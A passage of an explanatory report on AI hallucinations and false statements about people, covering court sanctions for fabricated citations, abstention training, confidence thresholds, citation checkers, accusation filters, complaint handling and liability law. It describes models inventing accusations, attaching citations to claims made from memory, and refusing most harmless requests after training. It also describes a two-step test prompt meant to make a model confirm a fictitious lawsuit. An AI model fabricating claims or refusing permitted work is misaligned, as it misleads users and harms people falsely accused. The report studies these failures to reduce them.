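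Trust is another cause, since some lawyers rely on colleagues who have not checked their work and others rely on the tool's brand. In *Farris*, a 2026 federal appeal, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product sold by the legal publisher that produces Westlaw. The court said the risk remained even with tools from trusted companies. Pfefferkorn argues that the makers of these tools should not let marketing obscure the warnings.

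Limited access to sources contributed to *Mata*, but it is a weaker excuse now. Hicks's organisation, the non-profit Free Law Project, offers a free tool that looks up American citations in a collection of more than 18 million. The tool can't show whether a later court has overturned a case, and services that show this usually require a paid subscription. Limited access also doesn't explain the West Midlands error, since anyone could have looked up West Ham's past matches online.

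Knowing that models give false answers is not enough to prevent errors. The lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, according to Brinsa. General training may teach people that models invent cases without getting them to read the cases they cite. The most common advice is also about invented cases, but the authorities in *Leiske* were real and the lawyer had misdescribed them.

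### Whether heavier penalties would help

The case for heavier penalties starts with cost. Suppose that checking a brief takes two hours and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. If the only risk is a $3,000 penalty, checking saves money only when the chance of a penalty exceeds 20%:

$600 ÷ $3,000 = 20%

With a penalty of $110,000, the figure falls to about 0.5%. Small fines also don't seem to deter everyone. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days.

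This calculation leaves out damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may cost more than the fine. More importantly, it applies only to lawyers who know they are taking a risk. A larger fine won't deter someone who believes that a tool only returns real cases, because they don't expect a penalty. Very large fines could also encourage people to hide mistakes, and most self-represented people could not pay them.

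The decline in cases during 2026 does not settle the argument, because penalties, models and checking tools all changed at once. The better approach is probably to make lawyers repay the costs they impose on opponents, and to keep the harshest penalties for those who conceal or repeat an error. Courts could also run an automatic citation check on every filing. If nearly every invented case led to a penalty, even $3,000 would make checking worthwhile. The automatic check would not catch real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed, so someone would still have to read the cited cases.

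### The minimum check in each setting

The checks below follow from the duties in these cases, though only some appear in a written rule. They apply the general procedure of tracing each claim to its source.

| Setting | Before anyone relies on the answer |
|---|---|
| Court filing | Open every cited decision, compare each quotation, confirm that the decision supports the argument, and check that no later court has overturned it |
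| Company chatbot | Compare its answers about prices, refunds, terms and staff with the company's current records, and repeat this whenever the records or the model change |
| Consultant's report | Have someone other than the author open every reference, and tell the client where AI contributed |
| Police or government advice | Trace every factual claim to a source outside the AI system, and label AI-assisted material so that senior staff know what they are approving |
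| News report | Confirm each accusation with a document or a person who has direct knowledge, ask its subject for a response, and apply the same standard to bought-in material |

British policing is moving towards written requirements on the use of AI. In September 2026 the inspectorate recommended that chief constables introduce robust quality checks for any AI-assisted intelligence, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate also wants new guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the results every time.

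If an error is found after an answer has been shared, the person responsible should correct the claim itself, not just the citation or the punctuation, and tell everyone who received the answer. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit told lawyers to alert the court and their opponents immediately and to disclose where the error came from. West Midlands Police gave parliament incorrect evidence twice, which the same practice would have prevented.

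## Reducing the harm as a provider or deployer

Providers can reduce false answers before they release a model, while people are using it, and after someone complains. Deployers control less of the system, but they can test it, limit the topics it discusses and handle complaints themselves. Most of these measures also block some true answers.

### Training a model to abstain

Because most tests reward guessing, a provider that wants abstention has to reward it deliberately. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and tried different rewards for "I don't know". If r is that reward and c is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering has the higher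 expected score when:

c − (1 − c) > r, which means c > (1 + r)/2

With r at 0.3, a model should answer only when it is more than 65% sure. The team trained Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, with this reward on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points, but right answers fell by almost 20.

The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. Before training, it had answered slightly less than half of them correctly, so answering everything would have scored below zero, while always abstaining earned 0.3 per question. On open-ended maths problems, Granite never abstained after training. It had almost never abstained before, so the training had almost no abstentions to reward. These results come from a test set of about 100 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

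Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tried to keep more of the right answers. During training, their model answers each question several times. The program penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer if at least one attempt is right, and rewards abstaining if every attempt fails. Much of the training comes before this stage and rewards only right answers, because a model rewarded too early for abstaining can learn to abstain on everything. The table compares the two studies. NaturalQuestions is a collection of questions that people typed into Google.

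| Model and questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions (Gao and colleagues) | None, but told it may abstain | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | Fixed scores: 1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, medical exams (Jha and colleagues) | None, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
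| | None, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| | Reward of 0.3 for abstaining | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Gao and colleagues report that KARL reduces hallucinations while improving accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with the same model trained only to answer correctly, KARL has a share of right answers nearly 14 percentage points lower and a share of wrong answers 27 points lower. KARL does better than the fixed scores if a wrong answer loses one point, but slightly worse if it loses three.

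Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, report no loss of accuracy from a related method, though the method outperformed fixed scores on only 17 of 31 datasets. All three studies used questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about how the trained models would answer a question about a private person.

### Answering only above a confidence threshold

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and add a second program that decides whether to display each answer. This works well only if the program's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% confidence are right.

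Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two such programs for Qwen3-14B. The simpler one asks the model whether its own answer is true, subtracts its score for "False" from its score for "True" to get z, and converts the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

The researchers chose α and β to fit 500 questions with known answers. For the other program, called a selector, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers. They then showed an answer only if p exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%.

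On trivia questions, the selector displayed more answers than the simpler program (31% against 20%, averaged over the two thresholds), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23%). It did much worse on NaturalQuestions, which the researchers had not used to set α and β. At the 85% threshold, no more than about 15% of the displayed answers should have been wrong, but the grading program marked 34% as wrong. Some of those were probably right, because the grading program accepted only exact matches. Even after some grades were corrected by hand, Terven and colleagues could not show that the selector was better than abstaining on every question.

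Confidence calibrated on trivia may be badly wrong for questions about a local builder. A provider therefore needs a calibration set that includes little-known people and firms, with enough verified answers to show when the model is overconfident.

### Testing for false claims about private people

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few published tests of this kind. Apertus 1.5 is an open model that Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released in October 2026, in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Before the release, testers used a two-step prompt written to make the model confirm a lawsuit that did not exist. They also checked whether it would generate a biography accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about that person's life. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian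 and Serbian.

The results varied considerably by language and name. The model usually refused to write a biography. When it did write one, it added a disclaimer or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person. It almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the team included because it has relatively little training text. Serbian was also the exception when the testers asked about harmful health advice. The team still released the model because they judged it better than other widely used open models.

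The report does not give the number of names or the failure rates, so nobody can compare the result with another model's. It is still a useful warning that a model's caution, if learned mainly in widely spoken languages, may not carry over to smaller ones. A false accusation in a smaller language such as Serbian can do its subject just as much damage where that language is spoken.

The team's automated tests show why a test for this purpose should use real people. The 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 87% of questions about invented entities, up from 27% in the previous version. But it still gave false answers to 71.5% of short questions about real entities, almost the same as before, and the larger model's rate of false answers rose from 54.0% to 59.6%. The smaller model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmless requests rose from 3.6% to 81.5% during its later training, but this did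 not make it reliably cautious about facts.

A provider could recruit volunteers who share a name with someone convicted of a crime, ask the model neutral and leading questions about them in every language it supports, and count false accusations separately from trivial errors. The test would have to be large, because if n independent answers contain no false accusation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation would therefore take about 30,000 independent answers with none.

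### Checking that the source supports the sentence

Retrieval helps only if the model bases its answer on the retrieved pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that up to 57% of the citations in retrieval-based answers were added afterwards to claims the model had generated from memory.

Programs that compare a claim with its source can miss claims that the source doesn't support. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed a fact in every passage given to a model, so any answer with the original fact had to come from memory. A standard checking program was no better than chance at separating these claims from properly sourced ones (it scored 0.53, against 0.5 for random guessing). The cited passage contained the stated value for 96.5% of the properly sourced claims but none of the 35 from memory, so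 a plain text search for the date or number would have done far better. Searching for a name, a town or a company number is just as simple, and it could have flagged the Munich overviews, whose cited article mentioned neither publisher.

Checkers also disagree with each other. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported, the other flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%. A provider that blocked every claim either checker flagged would lose 31% of the claims. Blocking only the claims both flagged would keep many more sound claims and probably more false ones.

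A checker's advertised catch rate can also be misleading. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a threshold set to catch 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of harder ones that people had labelled. Conflation is one of the harder cases, because the source often contains the right surname and offence. Tuning the checker on real examples of conflation would help, but would also send more answers to human reviewers.

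Checking is still worth doing despite these weaknesses. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports that automatic checking removed a net 10 errors from 64 answers and turned no right answer wrong. The model corrected all 33 of its unsupported claims when it received evidence against them, but none when the check returned no information. Combining a check with an instruction to abstain works better than the check alone. In Hintsanen's small test, the combination reduced false answers from 30–50% to at most 4%, though some answerable questions again went unanswered.

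### Stricter rules for accusations

A provider can apply a higher standard to sentences that accuse a named person or firm of a crime, fraud or professional misconduct. The system would display such a sentence only if a source makes the accusation and identifies the accused by name and one other detail, such as an occupation or a town. The sentence would also have to include who made the accusation and whether a court has ruled on it. If the answer failed any of these conditions, the user would see the links without a summary.

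Suppose a system gives 1,000,000 answers about named people or firms. If 1% are false and 5% of those are damaging, 500 answers wrongly describe a person or firm as, for example, a criminal or a fraud. A filter that stops 80% of these 500 answers leaves 100. If it also blocks 2% of the 990,000 true answers, that is 19,800 true answers blocked, or about 50 for each damaging falsehood it stops.

The filter is still worthwhile, because refused users lose much less than the people it protects would lose without it. If each refused user needs an extra minute to open the links, users lose 330 hours in total, or about 50 minutes for each of the 400 people protected. Few people would accept a public accusation of fraud to save strangers 50 minutes. The users also chose to ask and can look elsewhere. It is therefore fair for users to bear the inconvenience and for the provider to pay for building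 the filter and absorb any loss of business.

This reasoning fails when the blocked answer is a true warning. Someone about to pay a deposit to a dishonest roofer may lose thousands of pounds if the system leaves out the roofer's conviction. Blocking the answer then harms another innocent person, so the filter should let through accusations that a court record or regulator's notice clearly supports.

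Applying the filter only to accusations also reduces the number of refusals. If 3% of the true answers contain an accusation and the filter blocks a fifth of those, it refuses 5,940 true answers instead of 19,800. But all 5,940 contain true accusations, so the provider should have people review a sample to find out how many were useful warnings.

Deployers often have an easier choice. A shop's chatbot doesn't need to discuss strangers' criminal records, so the shop can block the whole subject and lose almost nothing.

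### Warnings that name the problem

A general disclaimer has uncertain legal value and gives readers nothing to act on, unlike a specific warning such as "These sources mention two people called Ashley MacIsaac, and this conviction may belong to the other one." Google's later overviews about the Munich publishers carried a warning of this kind.

A specific warning works only when the system has detected the ambiguity. It can also spread the accusation. For example, a notice that the system "could not confirm" a teacher's conviction for assault suggests to every reader that the teacher may have been convicted. If no source connects the person with the offence, the system should leave the accusation out.

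### Handling a complaint

The first step is to log the complaint, along with the question, the exact answer, the time, the product, the model version and any pages the system retrieved. The entry should also record what the company did about that answer. Even specialists can record the wrong response. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, found that a public record of ChatGPT's false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was labelled as if the system had been restricted. The label referred to Apple's suspension of its news summaries in Britain, which the article behind the record also mentioned.

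Staff should then try to reproduce the answer with the same model and settings. If an accusation appears in 2% of answers, they would need to generate 149 answers to have a better than 95% chance of seeing it. A provider can automate this, but the person complaining cannot. If the accusation does not reappear, the company should look for the original answer in its logs before rejecting the complaint.

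While engineers look for the cause, temporarily blocking the specific claim does less damage than blocking the person's name. The fix may be to exclude a bad page from retrieval, add a detail that separates two people, or change the model. Staff should then test variants of the question, including the name with a town, an employer or the word "scam", the same question in other languages, and the question with search off. Google's first correction for MacIsaac failed when someone added a town. Staff should also ask the model about the other person with the same name, in case the fix has suppressed true information, and rerun all the questions whenever the model changes.

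Finally, the company should tell the person who complained what it found, what it changed and how to reopen the complaint. Neither Holmen nor the Munich publishers received such a reply, and both disputes went further. A deployer that cannot change the model should still block the false answer in its own service, pass the complaint to the provider and reply to the person.

### Why ignoring a notice makes matters worse

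A provider cannot easily claim ignorance of a false sentence after a notice has identified it. If the sentence keeps appearing, an American public figure has evidence of actual malice from a known date, and a private plaintiff has evidence of carelessness. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Eugene Volokh's work on a related rule, under which people can become liable for a post if they leave it online after learning that it is defamatory. The Munich judges likewise expected Google to check its overviews once the publishers had complained.

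In the United States, a company takes a legal risk if it avoids reading complaints, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. The company has to investigate complaints, but it does not have to delete every answer that someone complains about, because some of those answers will be accurate.

### Advertised accuracy

A provider can also get into legal trouble by overstating its system's accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 (also 0.001%). The Texas attorney general's investigation found these figures "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative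 AI advertising*.

The Texas attorney general and Pieces announced a settlement in September 2024. The attorney general had relied on an ordinary consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and Pieces paid nothing, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). The company denied breaking the law or misstating its hallucination rate. If it advertises an accuracy figure, the settlement requires it to define the measure and explain how it calculated the result (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024).

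Those requirements would improve most advertising about hallucination rates, which often omits the denominator. They also show how much evidence a very low rate needs. By the 3/n rule, supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. At five minutes each, a clinician would need 25,000 hours to check them.

### Insurance

Standard American business liability policies cover libel under "personal and advertising injury", but they exclude statements that the policyholder published knowing they were false. If a policyholder ignored a notice that a statement was false, the insurer could therefore use that to refuse to pay. These policies also generally don't cover libel by publishers and search companies, which need separate media insurance.

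In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. One of them removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which would pay for claims over a chatbot's false accusation. Two shops with the same chatbot may therefore have different cover. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers defamation by generated text, and check whether its contract with the chatbot's provider requires the provider to pay for such claims.

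Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors. To set a sensible price, they need to know how often a system makes damaging false statements about people, which hardly anyone has measured.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it explicitly treats AI systems as products. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date. A deployer that sells someone else's system under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), it would be liable for injuries to people but not for their financial losses.

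The directive does not cover damage to reputation as such. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Only human beings can claim, so Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers could not have used it. MacIsaac could not have claimed for his cancelled concert either, because Article 6 does not cover financial loss alone.

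Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological damage. Someone who became clinically depressed after a chatbot called them a murderer might claim for the illness and for income lost because of it. They would also have to show that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Showing that a more cautious model exists would not be enough to prove this.

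Another obstacle is that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A provider would compare a chatbot's answer to the newspaper's advice. The claimant would reply that the software caused the harm by running as designed and generating the accusation. That reply is more persuasive when the chatbot invented the accusation than when it accurately summarized someone else's false article, but no court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new rules.

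The directive leaves defamation and data protection claims intact. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about whether to bring such rules back.
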